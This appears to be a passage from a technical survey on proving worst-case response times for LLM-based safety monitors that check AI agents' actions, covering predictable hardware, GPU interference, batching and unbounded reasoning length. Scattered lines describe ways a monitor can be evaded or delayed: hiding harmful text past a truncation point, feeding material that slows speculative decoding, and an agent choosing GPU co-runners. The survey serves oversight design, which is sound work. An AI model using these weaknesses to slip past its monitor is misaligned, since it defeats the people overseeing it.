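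The bounds also don't include an analysis of interference between cores. Instead, the paper adds a margin to every bound. In its measurements, most layers took about as long on four cores as on one, but the step that reads in the input took 3.4 times as many cycles. A margin based on a typical layer would have been too small for that step.

### A processor built around a fixed schedule

Hardware can prevent such interference. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor in which each core works only with its own small memory, called a scratchpad. Unlike a cache, a scratchpad holds only what the software puts there, so there are no unexpected misses. A separate management core controls all transfers between the scratchpads and main memory, following a schedule the compiler works out in advance. The other cores can't start transfers, so they never compete for memory.

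Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024) had already explained in *Work-in-Progress* how to get a bound for a whole network from such a design. The compiler divides the network into small tasks, and a separate tool computes a WCET bound for each one. The compiler then sets each task's start time, leaving enough time for the slowest possible memory transfers. The cores have no timing anomalies, so the bounds can be safely combined.

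The schedule requires a data flow that doesn't depend on the input. If the input determined which weights the processor needed next, the compiler couldn't plan the transfers. Kirschner and colleagues say that standard image networks meet this condition, but networks that change their structure or skip zeros need additional assumptions.

MultiVic is still a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The compiler for whole networks is future work, so the team tested the processor with a hand-written matrix multiplication. Measured execution times varied very little over 100 runs, but the paper gives no WCET bound.

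### From image networks to transformers

Transformers are also regular in structure. *Fast Transformer Inference on ARM-Based HMPSoCs* (2026) divides their layers into five types. One turns tokens into lists of numbers, one prepares these lists for attention, and one carries out attention, which combines information from different tokens. The other two are feed-forward layers and layers that add and rescale results. The lists stay the same length from layer to layer, so for a given model the amount of work depends only on the number of tokens.

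In an ordinary transformer, each token uses almost every weight once. A model with P parameters therefore needs about P × L multiplications for a prompt of L tokens. Attention adds up to 2 × n × d × L², where n is the number of layers and d the length of the lists. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens requires

- about 7 trillion multiplications with the weights, and
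- up to 0.26 trillion for attention.

A decode step with k tokens in the KV cache needs about P + 2 × n × d × k multiplications, or about 7.3 billion for the same model with 1,000 cached tokens. Once L and k have maximum values, every loop in the pass has a maximum number of iterations.

Programmers can pad every prompt to the maximum length or let the loops stop early for shorter prompts. Stopping early saves time on average, but the worst case is about the same. They can also prepare separate versions of the code for different ranges of length, so that short prompts have a smaller time bound than long ones. Some commercial AI chips already process LLM requests in such ranges, according to *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026). The makers of these chips don't disclose the internal design, so outsiders can measure and predict execution times but can't prove a bound.

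A transformer also needs exponentials and square roots, and general-purpose routines for these may take longer for some numbers than others. *Low Latency Transformer Inference on FPGAs for Physics Applications with hls4ml* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by looking up the values in tables. To turn attention scores into proportions, for example, the circuit looks up the exponential of each score, adds the results, looks up the inverse of the sum and multiplies. The number of steps is the same for all inputs.

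Their transformers take inputs of a fixed length and run on an FPGA in less than 2 microseconds. This may be the closest anyone has come to a transformer with a fixed execution time. But the largest of their three models has 9,135 parameters, and the time is for a dedicated circuit, not a WCET bound for software.

Other projects have some of the parts needed for a software bound. The compiler in *Toward Attention-based TinyML* (2024) turns small transformers into C code and plans the whole memory layout in advance. *Answer Fast* (2022) describes running the language model BERT on a chip whose compiler schedules every instruction. Over thousands of runs, BERT averaged 128.9 microseconds per run, with a standard deviation of 3.8 microseconds. The times varied little, but they are again measurements, not a guaranteed bound. A bound for a small transformer looks achievable, for instance by adding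 templates for the missing layers to ACETONE.

### Time spent on memory

The number of multiplications alone doesn't determine execution time. *Transformer-based Neural Beamforming for Real-Time Speech Enhancement on Smart Low-Power Hearable Devices* (2026) gives an example from a small transformer for hearing devices. The first version stored the attention scores for all parts of a layer at once, which required slow external memory. It took 9.25 million cycles. Computing one part at a time reduced this to 3.70 million, and working row by row reduced it to 2.22 million. The same network can therefore have very different WCET bounds, depending on how its code uses memory.

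Memory traffic can also take much longer than the calculation. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) presents a system that maps the occupied space around a car from camera images. For one step, the paper proves that the calculation takes about 4.7 ms. With the necessary data transfers, the step took 52.5 ms in a typical run and up to 88.7 ms when other programs were using the memory heavily. Across the whole system, the proven times add up to 11.6 ms of the roughly 1.3 seconds spent on each set of images.

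LLMs are particularly exposed to this problem, because each decode step has to read almost all of the weights again.

### When the work depends on the input

Some networks save time by doing less work on some inputs, but a safe bound still has to cover the input that needs the most work.

Many recent LLMs use expert routing, in which a small part of the network selects a few groups of weights, called experts, for each token. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, ran a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. If the number of experts per token is fixed, so is the number of multiplications, but the weights needed are not known in advance.

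With a long prompt, the division of work among processors can vary too. Suppose eight processors hold one expert each, and the model sends each of 1,000 tokens to one expert. If the tokens spread evenly, each processor handles 125. In the worst case, they all go to the same processor, which needs eight times as long. Designers can limit the number of tokens per expert, but tokens over the limit miss their chosen expert, which could change the monitor's verdict.

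Other networks skip calculations that would contribute little or nothing, such as multiplications by zero. This doesn't make execution time less predictable if the amount skipped is always the same. Que and colleagues compared two camera models that both skip most of the space around the car. The standard deviation of execution time was 1.1% of the mean for the model that does a fixed amount of work, and 27.5% for the model whose work depends on the image. The slowest run of the second model took 2.75 times as long as its median run.

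These slow runs were also hard to predict, because execution time had almost no correlation with the number of objects in the scene. A third model skips nothing, so its work is fixed, but its execution time still varied by 12.6% on the same shared machine.

A network with early exit stops as soon as an intermediate result looks clear enough, for instance after 12 of its 32 layers. Its WCET bound has to include all 32 layers and the time for the checks in between. Early exit therefore raises the bound slightly, even if it halves the average time. Skipping zeros has the same effect if the program has to search for them first.

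### How large the gap is

MultiVic's test gives a rough idea of how long a predictable processor would need to run an LLM. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion, multiplications. The fastest version, with eight cores, took a median of 728,548,804 cycles, or about 4.3 seconds at 168 MHz. One token of a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 6.5 times as many multiplications, which would take about 28 seconds at the same rate. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would take almost eight hours.

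The real figure could be higher or lower. The test reused each weight many times after loading it, while a decode step uses each weight only once, so a single token could take longer than 28 seconds. The model might not fit, because the board has 4.5 GB of memory and 7 billion weights take 7 GB at one byte each.

On the other hand, the processor performed only about 1.5 multiplications per cycle in the test. It could do 128 per cycle if its multipliers were always busy with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, a token would take a third of a second and the prompt about five and a half minutes. A purpose-built chip could also run faster than an FPGA.

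Even five and a half minutes is far too long for most monitors. In tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, LlamaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, took an average of 0.83 seconds per verdict. The gap looks even larger when estimated from the racing car's controller, which has an actual WCET bound. If each connection took as long as it does in that controller, Patmos would need more than six hours for a single token of the 7-billion-parameter model.

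### Monitors that answer in one token

An LLM monitor that answers in one token is the easiest kind to give a timing guarantee, because it has only waiting time and prefill time to bound. A designer who wants such a guarantee would do best to choose a model without expert routing and set a maximum prompt length.

That maximum has to cover the monitor's instructions, its policies and the text to be checked. The designer also has to decide what happens to longer texts:

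- If the program cuts them off, an attacker can put the harmful part at the end, where the monitor never reads it.
- If the program splits them and checks each piece, it needs several passes, and there is a bound only if the total length has a limit. The monitor may also miss harm that is visible only when the pieces are read together.
- If the program rejects them or sends them to a person, the bound on the pass still holds, but some harmless requests are blocked or delayed.

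The bound also has to include the time to split the text into tokens, which the measurements in *Answer Fast* leave out. This step loops over the characters, so bounding its time also requires a limit on the length of the raw text.

A static bound seems achievable for a very small monitor. A model with 10 million parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens needs about as many multiplications as MultiVic's test, which took 4.3 seconds. If the processor's multipliers were always busy, the pass would take about 50 ms. Whether a model of that size is accurate enough depends on the task. Monitors with billions of parameters need a GPU or another fast accelerator to answer within seconds, so a bound for them depends on how predictable that hardware is.

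## Timing on accelerators and shared servers

Most LLM monitors run on GPUs, often in shared servers, and both make a WCET bound much harder to get. GPU makers don't publish enough about their chips for outsiders to build a safe timing model, and programs that share a chip slow each other down by amounts that researchers can measure but not bound. A shared server processes many users' requests together, so the time for one verdict depends on what everyone else sends. Nobody appears to have proved a WCET bound for an LLM on a GPU. In the nearest results, researchers start from a measured or assumed limit on execution time and prove a bound on response time from it.

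### What GPU makers keep secret

A GPU has thousands of simple cores, arranged in groups. Nvidia's AD102 chip, for example, has 18,432 cores in groups of 128. Each group has its own small cache, and all groups share a larger cache and the main memory. A forward pass consists of many kernels, which are small programs that each run on many cores at once. The CPU launches the kernels, and a scheduler inside the GPU determines when each one starts and on which cores.

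Nvidia discloses little about this scheduler and keeps the encoding of the chip's instructions secret. The fastest code for multiplying matrices comes in closed-source libraries, which use different kernels for different matrix sizes, and an update may change which kernel is used for a given size. Engineers who want a static bound therefore have no timing model of the processor, and they can read the machine code only with Nvidia's tools or by reverse engineering.

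Researchers who filled the gaps with guesses have got wrong bounds. Bakita and Anderson, in *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, examined three published methods for real-time work on GPUs and found a false assumption in each:

- One method assumes that the GPU can always copy data in both directions at the same time. In fact, two copies can block each other.
- Another lets an urgent task interrupt a less urgent one, and assumes that the interruption stops all of the other task's work. Some of that work can continue and get in the way.
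- The third assumes that kernels start in the order in which the program launches them. In a series of ten, the GPU can start the tenth before the ninth.

The scheduler also has limits that a programmer can easily overlook. Bakita and Anderson launched kernels from nine independent queues on a GPU that has only eight internal channels for them by default. The ninth queue had to wait until the GPU had started everything in the first, even though some cores were idle. With nine channels, the delay disappeared. They confirmed their scheduling rules on nine GPUs released between 2016 and 2022, but excluded some older models that behaved too differently. A bound based on such rules needs new experiments for each generation of chips.

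Execution time also varies because a GPU slows its clock when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Engineers can remove most of this variation by locking the clock at a speed the chip can sustain, though this reduces performance. The CPU that launches the kernels can stall too. On ordinary PC processors, the firmware can interrupt everything, including the operating system, and the resulting delay is easy to mistake for a problem in the GPU software.

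### How much programs on one GPU slow each other down

*Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (Elvinger, Strati and colleagues, 2025) measures how other programs on the same GPU slow an LLM's decode steps. When Llama-3.1-8B had an H100, a data-centre GPU, to itself, nine out of ten tokens took at most 7.53 ms each. This figure rose to 16.56 ms when the team added a program that only sleeps for about 10 ms at a time.

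The sleeping program did no work, but it occupied 2,048 of the 65,536 registers (the storage slots closest to the cores) in each core group. One of the LLM's kernels needs 64,512 registers, so it couldn't start until the sleeping program had finished. An engineer couldn't have predicted this delay from the LLM's code alone.

The operator can prevent such blocking by giving each program its own core groups, but the programs still share the large cache and the main memory. Elvinger and colleagues ran Llama on 64 of the 132 core groups and a data-copying program on the other 68. Llama processed eight requests at a time, each with a prompt of 16,384 tokens.

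| Setting | Time per token for nine out of ten tokens (ms) |
|---|---|
| Llama alone, on the whole GPU | 14.2 |
| Llama alone, on 64 core groups | 16.9 |
| Copying program uses 27% of memory bandwidth | 17.6 |
| Copying program uses 51% | 18.4 |
| Copying program uses 69% | 19.9 |
| Copying program uses 81% | 22.0 |

The heaviest load doesn't always cause the largest slowdown. When two copying programs each handled 8 MB of data, neither slowed the other down. At 16 MB each, their inputs and outputs no longer fit together in the shared cache, and one of them took 2.15 times as long as it did alone. Above 26 MB, the slowdown was only about 12%, because the program got little benefit from the cache even alone. An engineer who tested only small and very large amounts of data would have missed the worst case.

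*PairSight* (2026), a tool that predicts such slowdowns, approximates the time of an operation on its own core groups as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

T_compute is the time for the calculation, and N_miss is the number of accesses to the shared cache and memory. L_base is the time for one access on an idle chip, and Q_shared is the extra wait other programs cause. Decode steps have a high N_miss because they read almost all the weights, so they are sensitive to Q_shared. A WCET bound would need a safe maximum for Q_shared, which depends on what the other programs do and on hardware the maker doesn't describe. *PairSight* instead learns from measurements. *Mosaic* (2026) likewise predicts the expected slowdown of two kernels from profiles of each one running alone. This helps an operator decide which programs to run together, but a run can still be slower than predicted.

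Ordinary CPU programs can cause the same problem for a monitor on a small local machine. *Ripple* (2026) measured a GB10, a chip whose CPU and GPU share one memory with a nominal speed of 273 GB per second. Each decode step of Qwen3-8B reads about 16.4 GB, so it takes at least 60 ms even if the GPU gets all of that bandwidth. When a CPU program copied data at the same time, the CPU and GPU together reached only 190 GB per second. If the GPU got half of that, a step would take about 170 ms. The usual priority settings could not change the GPU's share, and Nvidia's measuring tools have no counter for memory traffic on this chip.

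Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, one of two ways the company offers to divide a GPU among programs, limits each program to a share of the core groups but doesn't determine which ones it gets. In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, Bakita and Anderson ran three programs with a limit of 50% each. After one had finished, the remaining two stayed on the same half of the chip while the other half was idle. Programs that share core groups can run up to 100 times slower, according to earlier work that Bakita and Anderson cite. Their tool, nvtaskset, assigns programs to specific core groups, but it needs a separate method to divide the memory.

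The second option, Multi-Instance GPU, divides the hardware into fixed parts and can also divide the memory. It is available only on expensive data-centre GPUs, and Bakita and Anderson found that it reduces performance by 6% to 15%. It is probably the best isolation commercially available for a monitor that has to share a GPU, but it still doesn't provide the missing timing model.

These measurements mostly involve programs that interfere by accident. In *Making Powerful Enemies on NVIDIA GPUs*, Yandrofski, Chen and colleagues use programs that deliberately compete for the GPU's shared resources. Such tests are a better guide for a monitor that shares a chip with the agent it watches, since the agent may be able to choose what else runs there. They still give only the longest time observed under the attacks that researchers thought to test.

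### Bounds that start from assumed kernel times

Real-time researchers have proved response-time bounds for GPUs despite these problems, usually by taking the execution times of the parts as given. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common model that divides a task into alternating CPU and GPU segments and assigns a WCET to each. The analysis then calculates how long the segments may have to wait for other tasks.

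Nvidia's driver lets programs take turns on the GPU. If three programs get 2 ms each, every program can run for 2 ms out of every 6. A forward pass that needs 20 ms of GPU time takes ten turns, so it finishes within 60 ms, plus the time to switch between programs. *GCAPS* (2024) gives what it calls the first formal worst-case analysis of this default scheme and presents a driver that lets more important tasks interrupt less important ones. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and He, 2026) bounds the completion time of a group of kernels that depend on each other. Its method needs no special hardware and lowered the worst-case completion time by up to 32.8% compared with earlier methods.

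This work is useful because it removes waiting as an unknown. But the example also depends on the pass taking 20 ms, and on a GPU that figure comes from measurement. If the pass sometimes takes 25 ms, it needs thirteen turns and up to 78 ms, including waiting.

Engineers can also let only one program use the GPU at a time, as a task manager in Nvidia's software for cars does. This keeps other GPU programs from interfering but wastes capacity. In a test by Bakita and Anderson, an image-recognition network used only 40% of the GPU's core groups on average. Zhang and Mueller report in *curtSCHED* that embedded GPUs also have a fixed built-in scheduling policy and can't interrupt a running kernel within one program. An urgent check may have to wait for the longest kernel of whatever is running.

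### Chips with a schedule fixed by the compiler

Groq, an American chip company, designed a processor that avoids most of these problems. It has no caches and doesn't reorder instructions. The compiler schedules every instruction and data movement by clock cycle, so the number of cycles a forward pass takes can be calculated before the chip runs it. MultiVic uses the same idea, but Groq's chip is fast enough for commercial LLMs. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross.

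The drawback is that large models need many chips. The first version of the chip holds only about 230 MB of data, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs more than 300 of them. The compiler must then schedule the connections between the chips as well.

A fixed schedule covers the time from when the input is on the chip to when the output is ready. It doesn't cover the time spent preparing the input on the CPU, waiting in the queue for the chip or crossing the network, and it doesn't determine how many tokens the model writes. *Latency-Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models for Natural-Language Robot Navigation* lists a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on Groq among the hosted models that answered a robot's requests in under two seconds. That is quick for a model of this size, but a customer who calls it over the internet gets only a measured response time, without a guaranteed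 maximum.

For a monitor that answers in one token, such a chip on the operator's own premises could make a WCET bound feasible. The operator would need the cycle count from the compiler, a fixed clock speed and separate bounds for the CPU and the data transfers. An outside engineer would also need enough documentation to check the manufacturer's timing claims.

### How a server mixes requests

A decode step has to read the model's weights whether it produces a token for one request or for thirty, so serving one request at a time leaves most of a GPU's computing power unused. Elvinger and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that the decode phase of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used less than 10% of that power. Operators avoid this waste with continuous batching, in which each forward pass produces one new token for every active request, and requests can join or leave the batch between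 passes.

When a server batches requests, each pass takes as long as the whole batch needs. Tsai measured the effect on two older GPUs, with answers of about 16 tokens. A request took about 236 ms alone and about 590 ms when the server was continuously processing four at once.

New requests cause a bigger problem, because prefill handles the whole prompt in one go. A long prompt could hold up everyone else's next token for seconds. Chunked prefill splits the prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each pass, up to a maximum number of tokens called the token budget. (This budget limits the work in one pass. A token cap limits the length of one answer.)

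*Dynamic Micro-Batch and Token-Budget Scheduling for IoT-Scale Pipeline-Parallel LLM Inference* explains that changing the token budget shifts delay from one group of requests to another. With a small budget, active requests get their tokens at short intervals, but new ones wait longer for their first token, since a prompt of 8,000 tokens needs at least 16 passes at 500 tokens per pass. With a large budget the prompt finishes sooner, but *VelServe* (Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single pass can then take close to a second.

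Queue order also matters. If the server handles requests in order of arrival, a short request can wait behind several long prompts. Datta and colleagues serve the shortest prompt first, because their deadlines are longer for longer prompts. That may be a bad rule for a monitor that reads an agent's whole history, since its prompt is long but its verdict may be needed quickly.

Some operators run prefill and decoding on separate GPUs. This keeps prompt processing out of the decode steps, but requests still have to join the decode batch once their prompts are processed. In the system that Datta and colleagues studied, each pass with a new arrival took 170 to 185 ms, exceeding the 150 ms target no matter how many requests joined.

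### When the server runs out of memory

The KV cache grows with every token, and nobody knows in advance how large it will get. *Queueing, Predictions, and Large Language Models* names this changing need for memory as one reason LLM requests are hard to schedule.

If the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is stored at two bytes per number, its weights fill 14 GB and each token in the KV cache takes about 0.5 MB. A GPU with 24 GB of memory then has room for about 19,000 tokens. If 16 requests arrive with prompts of 600 tokens each, they fit, with 9,600 tokens in total. But if each request then generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 25,600, which is more than the GPU can hold.

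At some point the server has to remove a request's KV cache to make room. It can move the cache to the CPU's memory and bring it back later, or delete it and repeat the prefill for the prompt and the output generated so far. Either way, the request is delayed because the outputs of other requests were long. An operator can prevent this by reserving memory for each request's maximum length before it starts, but then only 11 of the 16 requests could run at once, and the rest would wait.

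Servers also keep the KV cache for text that many prompts share, such as a monitor's instructions and policies. If the stored copy is still there, the next request can skip that part of the prefill. A safe bound has to include the time for the full prefill, because other requests may have pushed the copy out.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up an LLM by having a small model predict the next few tokens. The large model checks all the predictions in one pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own. If the small model predicts four tokens, each round produces between one and five.

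Suppose an ordinary decode step takes 30 ms. With speculative decoding, the four guesses take 12 ms and the check 32 ms, so a round takes 44 ms. An answer of 100 tokens would then need:

- 3.0 seconds without speculative decoding,
- 0.9 seconds if every guess is right, and
- 4.4 seconds if the first guess is wrong in every round.

Speculative decoding lowers the average time but raises the bound by almost half. It also makes execution time depend on the text, because the small model predicts common phrases more easily than unusual ones. Someone could deliberately slow a monitor by giving it material that leads to unusual reasoning. A designer who needs a guarantee should probably switch speculative decoding off, either entirely or just for the monitor's requests.

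### Why a budget in tokens isn't a budget in seconds

A server can count tokens exactly, but a token budget alone doesn't determine how long a pass takes, because the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *FairBatching* that some of the work in a pass grows with the number of new tokens, while attention also has to read the KV cache of every request in the batch.

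In the example model, a pass that produces one token for each of 32 requests always handles 32 new tokens. If each request has 100 tokens in its KV cache, the GPU reads about 16 GB, nearly all of it weights. If each has 2,000, it reads about 48 GB.

Lyu and colleagues found that estimates of a pass's duration based only on the number of new tokens were wrong by up to 5.2% in either direction. This error is small but may be larger where context lengths vary more. Their scheduler instead gives each pass a time budget and predicts its duration from the number of new tokens and the total context. This prediction is more accurate but still fitted to past measurements, so it doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

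Even good predictions fail occasionally. Datta and colleagues tested a scheduler called Medha, which adds work to each pass until the predicted time reaches the limit of 150 ms. No pass was predicted to exceed the limit, but between 1.4% and 4% did, depending on the model, because some predictions were too low and the CPU sometimes stalled. A late pass delays every request in the batch, and a long answer goes through hundreds of passes. If 1% of passes are late and the delays are independent, about 95% of 300-token answers include at least one late pass.

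VelServe, the scheduler that Datta and colleagues propose, plans each pass to end well before the limit, with a margin based on the errors of its recent predictions. It calculates the allowed rate of late passes from the share of answers that may contain one. If at most 0.5% of 300-token answers may have a late pass, it is enough that at most one pass in 60,000 is late, because the expected number of late passes per answer is then 0.005. This holds even if delays cluster. In the tests, at most 0.02% of passes were late. For Qwen3-8B, though, the margin had to grow from 2.3 ms to about 50 ms, a third of the limit.

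The margin is still based on past data, and measuring an event that happens once in 60,000 passes requires a very long record. VelServe also offers stricter timing than most monitors need. A person listening to a synthetic voice notices each pause, but a monitor's user cares only about when the verdict arrives, so one slow pass in 300 hardly matters if the others are quick.

FairBatching sets deadlines that suit a monitor better. Token j is due at the arrival time plus an allowance for the first token plus j times an allowance per token. With allowances of 500 ms and 50 ms, as in one experiment, a verdict at token 300 is due 15.5 seconds after arrival. The server can catch up after a slow pass, as long as the total stays on schedule. The scheduler tries to meet these deadlines but can miss them when too many requests arrive.

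### Attempts to guarantee response times

Operators usually judge a scheduler by its medians and percentiles. For instance, *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (Bari, Hegde and de Veciana, 2025) reports a median time to the first token 53% lower than an earlier scheduler's. Such results give little information about the slowest request.

Queueing theory can at least show when a server is certain to fall behind. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, Nie, Si and Zhou (2026) derive conditions for a stable queue that account for both computing power and KV-cache memory. An unstable queue grows without limit, so no response-time bound is possible. Stability alone doesn't guarantee a bound either, because even a stable queue can occasionally get very long if requests arrive at random.

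In *Formal schedulability analysis for LLM inference* (2026), Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi apply response-time analysis, the method engineers use for CPU tasks, to a single GPU that serves an LLM. According to Tsai, the paper's system, Chronos, admits a request only if a test shows that its first token and all later tokens will arrive on time. The test assumes a formula for the longest time each pass can take and a maximum length for each answer. In simulations at ten times the normal load, no admitted request missed its deadline.

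The proof assumes that the formula for the pass times is accurate, so an admitted request can be late if the real GPU is sometimes slower. The test can also be very strict, because its bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the server's capacity in use. The factor is 2 at half load, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Tsai adapted the test to a server that handles four requests at once, and found that a safe setting rejected every request with a deadline of 1.2 seconds or less. A looser setting admitted requests, but 91% missed a deadline of 600 ms. Chronos itself may do better than this adaptation on the kind of server it was designed for.

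Tsai's own method reserves capacity for a protected class of requests. It assumes that a learned program decides which other requests to admit and may decide wrongly. A simple guard admits a fixed number of protected requests per second, whatever the program recommends, and puts them ahead of all others in the queue.

To test the guard, Tsai distorted the learned program's predictions in four ways and ran each version ten times. None of the 2,880 protected requests missed the 1.82-second deadline. Without the guard, 86% to 94% of requests missed it. The answers were only about 16 tokens long.

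The paper also gives a bound on the response time R of a protected request:

R ≤ s × (1 + ⌈B / C⌉)

Here s is the longest time to process one request, B is the number of protected requests admitted per second, and C is the number of requests the server can process at once. A protected request may first wait up to s for a running request to finish, because the server doesn't interrupt it. The server then processes the protected requests in groups of C. With s = 660 ms and B = C = 4, the bound is 1.32 seconds.

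The successful test admitted up to six protected requests per second, so the bound was 1.98 seconds, longer than the deadline. The theory therefore doesn't explain why all 2,880 requests were on time. This was partly because the worst combination of arrivals never occurred.

The bound also depends on several conditions:

- **Execution time.** No request takes longer than 660 ms to process. The longest observed time was 601 ms, and Tsai doesn't claim that 660 ms is a proven WCET.
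- **Capacity.** The server can keep up with the protected requests, and none are left over from one second to the next. When the reserved load was 119% of capacity, 69% of the protected requests were late.
- **Similar length.** The guard counts requests and not tokens. When some protected requests had much longer answers, 62% of the admitted ones missed their deadline.
- **Reliable labels.** The server knows which requests are protected. In a separate test of another queueing system, with simulated models, swapping the labels made five requests late that had all been on time before.

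Requests in the same run affect each other, so the 2,880 requests are weaker evidence than 2,880 independent ones would be, and Tsai counts runs instead. Each of the four settings had ten runs, all without a failure, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval for each setting's failure rate still reaches 31%.

With real, uneven traffic, the guard rejected a third of the protected requests because too many arrived at once. All the requests it admitted were on time. For a chatbot, a quick rejection may be better than a late answer, but a monitor that rejects a request hasn't checked it.

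Long answers would need much longer deadlines. In tests with answers of 64 to 256 tokens, Tsai's machine took about 183 + 14.9ℓ ms to produce ℓ tokens while handling four requests at once. At 256 tokens that is about 4 seconds, and the bound is twice as long. If the same pattern holds for longer answers, a monitor that reasons for 1,000 tokens would take about 15 seconds and need a deadline of about 30 seconds.

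### A dedicated machine or a remote service

An operator who gives the monitor its own machine can remove most of these dependencies. No other user's requests can affect the monitor, and the operator can set the machine to process one request at a time, turn off speculative decoding, lock the clock and reserve enough memory for the longest permitted prompt and answer.

Waiting time is also easier to bound. If each agent must wait for a verdict before requesting another, it never has more than one request in the queue. With five agents and at most 3 seconds per verdict, a request waits for at most four others, or 12 seconds, and gets its own verdict within 15 seconds. The 3-second maximum would still be an assumption, because the GPU has no proven WCET and the length of the answer needs a limit.

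A dedicated GPU is an expensive way to run a monitor, because it is idle whenever there is nothing to check and uses little of its computing power when decoding a single answer. An operator with many agents might batch requests up to a fixed maximum size and use the measured time of a full batch for every request. This raises the time for a typical verdict but lets the same GPU check more actions.

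With a remote service, the customer controls almost nothing except the prompt and the token cap. The provider decides how to batch requests and can change the hardware or software without notice. Zou and colleagues note that real-time research mostly avoids virtualised cloud servers, where several customers share physical machines, because the unpredictable timing can easily break a guarantee. The public internet adds delays with no upper limit.

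In the robot-navigation tests, GPT-4o answered in 1.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. DeepSeek V3.1 took 2.1 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds. Both wrote only about 30 tokens per answer, so differences in answer length probably explain little of the gap.

A remote monitor can be good enough for an agent whose commands can wait, but a moving vehicle or robot can't rely on one to answer in time.

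## Why the number of reasoning tokens has no useful bound

Even if engineers could prove a time limit for every forward pass, they would still need to know how many passes a verdict takes. Generation normally ends when the model emits its stop token, which marks the end of the answer. Otherwise, it ends when it reaches the token cap.

The two exits can be far apart. Take an illustrative monitor with at most 0.2 seconds of waiting, 0.15 seconds for prefill and 0.01 seconds per decode step. If a typical verdict is complete after 120 tokens, it takes

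0.2 + 0.15 + 119 × 0.01 = 1.54 seconds

With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the bound is

0.2 + 0.15 + 4,095 × 0.01 = 41.3 seconds

This bound is safe but 27 times the typical time. Tightening it without lowering the cap would require a proof that the model always stops earlier.

### Why loop analysis fails

Wilhelm and colleagues point out that to bound a loop, a WCET tool needs the possible values of the variables in the loop's exit condition. In the function that checks ten sensor readings, the variable is a counter.

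On each pass, an LLM scores every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. In the simplest case, the generation loop ends when the stop token has the highest score. That score depends on billions of learned weights and on all the text so far, including the model's own output. It might rise after 50 tokens, fall when the model starts revising its reasoning, and rise again after 900. Nothing in the code moves the score steadily towards the level that would end the loop.

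A static analysis tool could try to compute a range for each token's score. But if the stop token's range overlaps with any other token's range, the tool has to assume that the loop continues. It has to assume the same in each later round until the program's token count reaches the cap, so the bound it returns is the cap that the operator set.

### The undecidability argument

In theory, no tool can work for every transformer, though a cleverer one might do better for some models. The argument uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer with unlimited memory. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers that generate text token by token can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, as *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) recounts. Merrill and Sabharwal later adapted the proof to decoder-only transformers, the type used in most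 LLMs. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), they had to modify the architecture slightly.

For any program, one can construct a transformer that writes out the program's steps and emits its stop token when the program halts. No tool can determine, for every transformer and prompt, whether the stop token will ever appear, because that would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

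However, these proofs are about idealised transformers. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 14 such works and found that all let the context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can consider at once) grow. Most also let the numerical precision grow. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision and the number of weights fixed, but still needs a longer window for programs that use more memory.

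A real model has a fixed context window and fixed precision. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single model of this kind can't even do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length. One reason is that the numbers encoding each token's position eventually repeat when the model rounds them.

A limit always exists for a real model. If the program stops when the context window is full, no answer can be longer than the window. But at 0.01 seconds per token, filling a window of 128,000 tokens could take about 21 minutes.

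Some systems keep generating text after the context window is full by summarising or dropping old text. Cui and colleagues show that a system that summarises in a simple way needs only a fixed amount of working memory. It therefore has a finite number of possible states, and if it always picks the highest-scoring token, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever. Running the model for long enough would in principle show which happens, but this is impractical because a window of 4,096 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁰⁴⁸⁰ possible contents.

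For monitors that use tools, even the context window may not set a limit. Qiao and colleagues prove that agents built from fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine. An operator who uses such an agent as a monitor has to limit the tokens per call, the number of model calls and the time for each tool.

### Whether verification could prove a smaller limit

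The undecidability argument rules out a method that works for all transformers, but not a proof about one particular monitor. Such a proof might show that the monitor emits its stop token within 300 tokens for every prompt of up to 2,000 tokens.

Neural-network verification aims at proofs of this general form. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the task as showing that a network's output has some property for all inputs in a given set. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer.

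These ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next layer adds the two results. The sum is always 2x, so it lies between −2 and 2. But the simple method treats x + y and x − y as independent numbers between −2 and 2, and so gets a range from −4 to 4. Better methods track how such values depend on each other, but they use more memory. Exact verification is NP-complete even for networks with the simple ReLU activation, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

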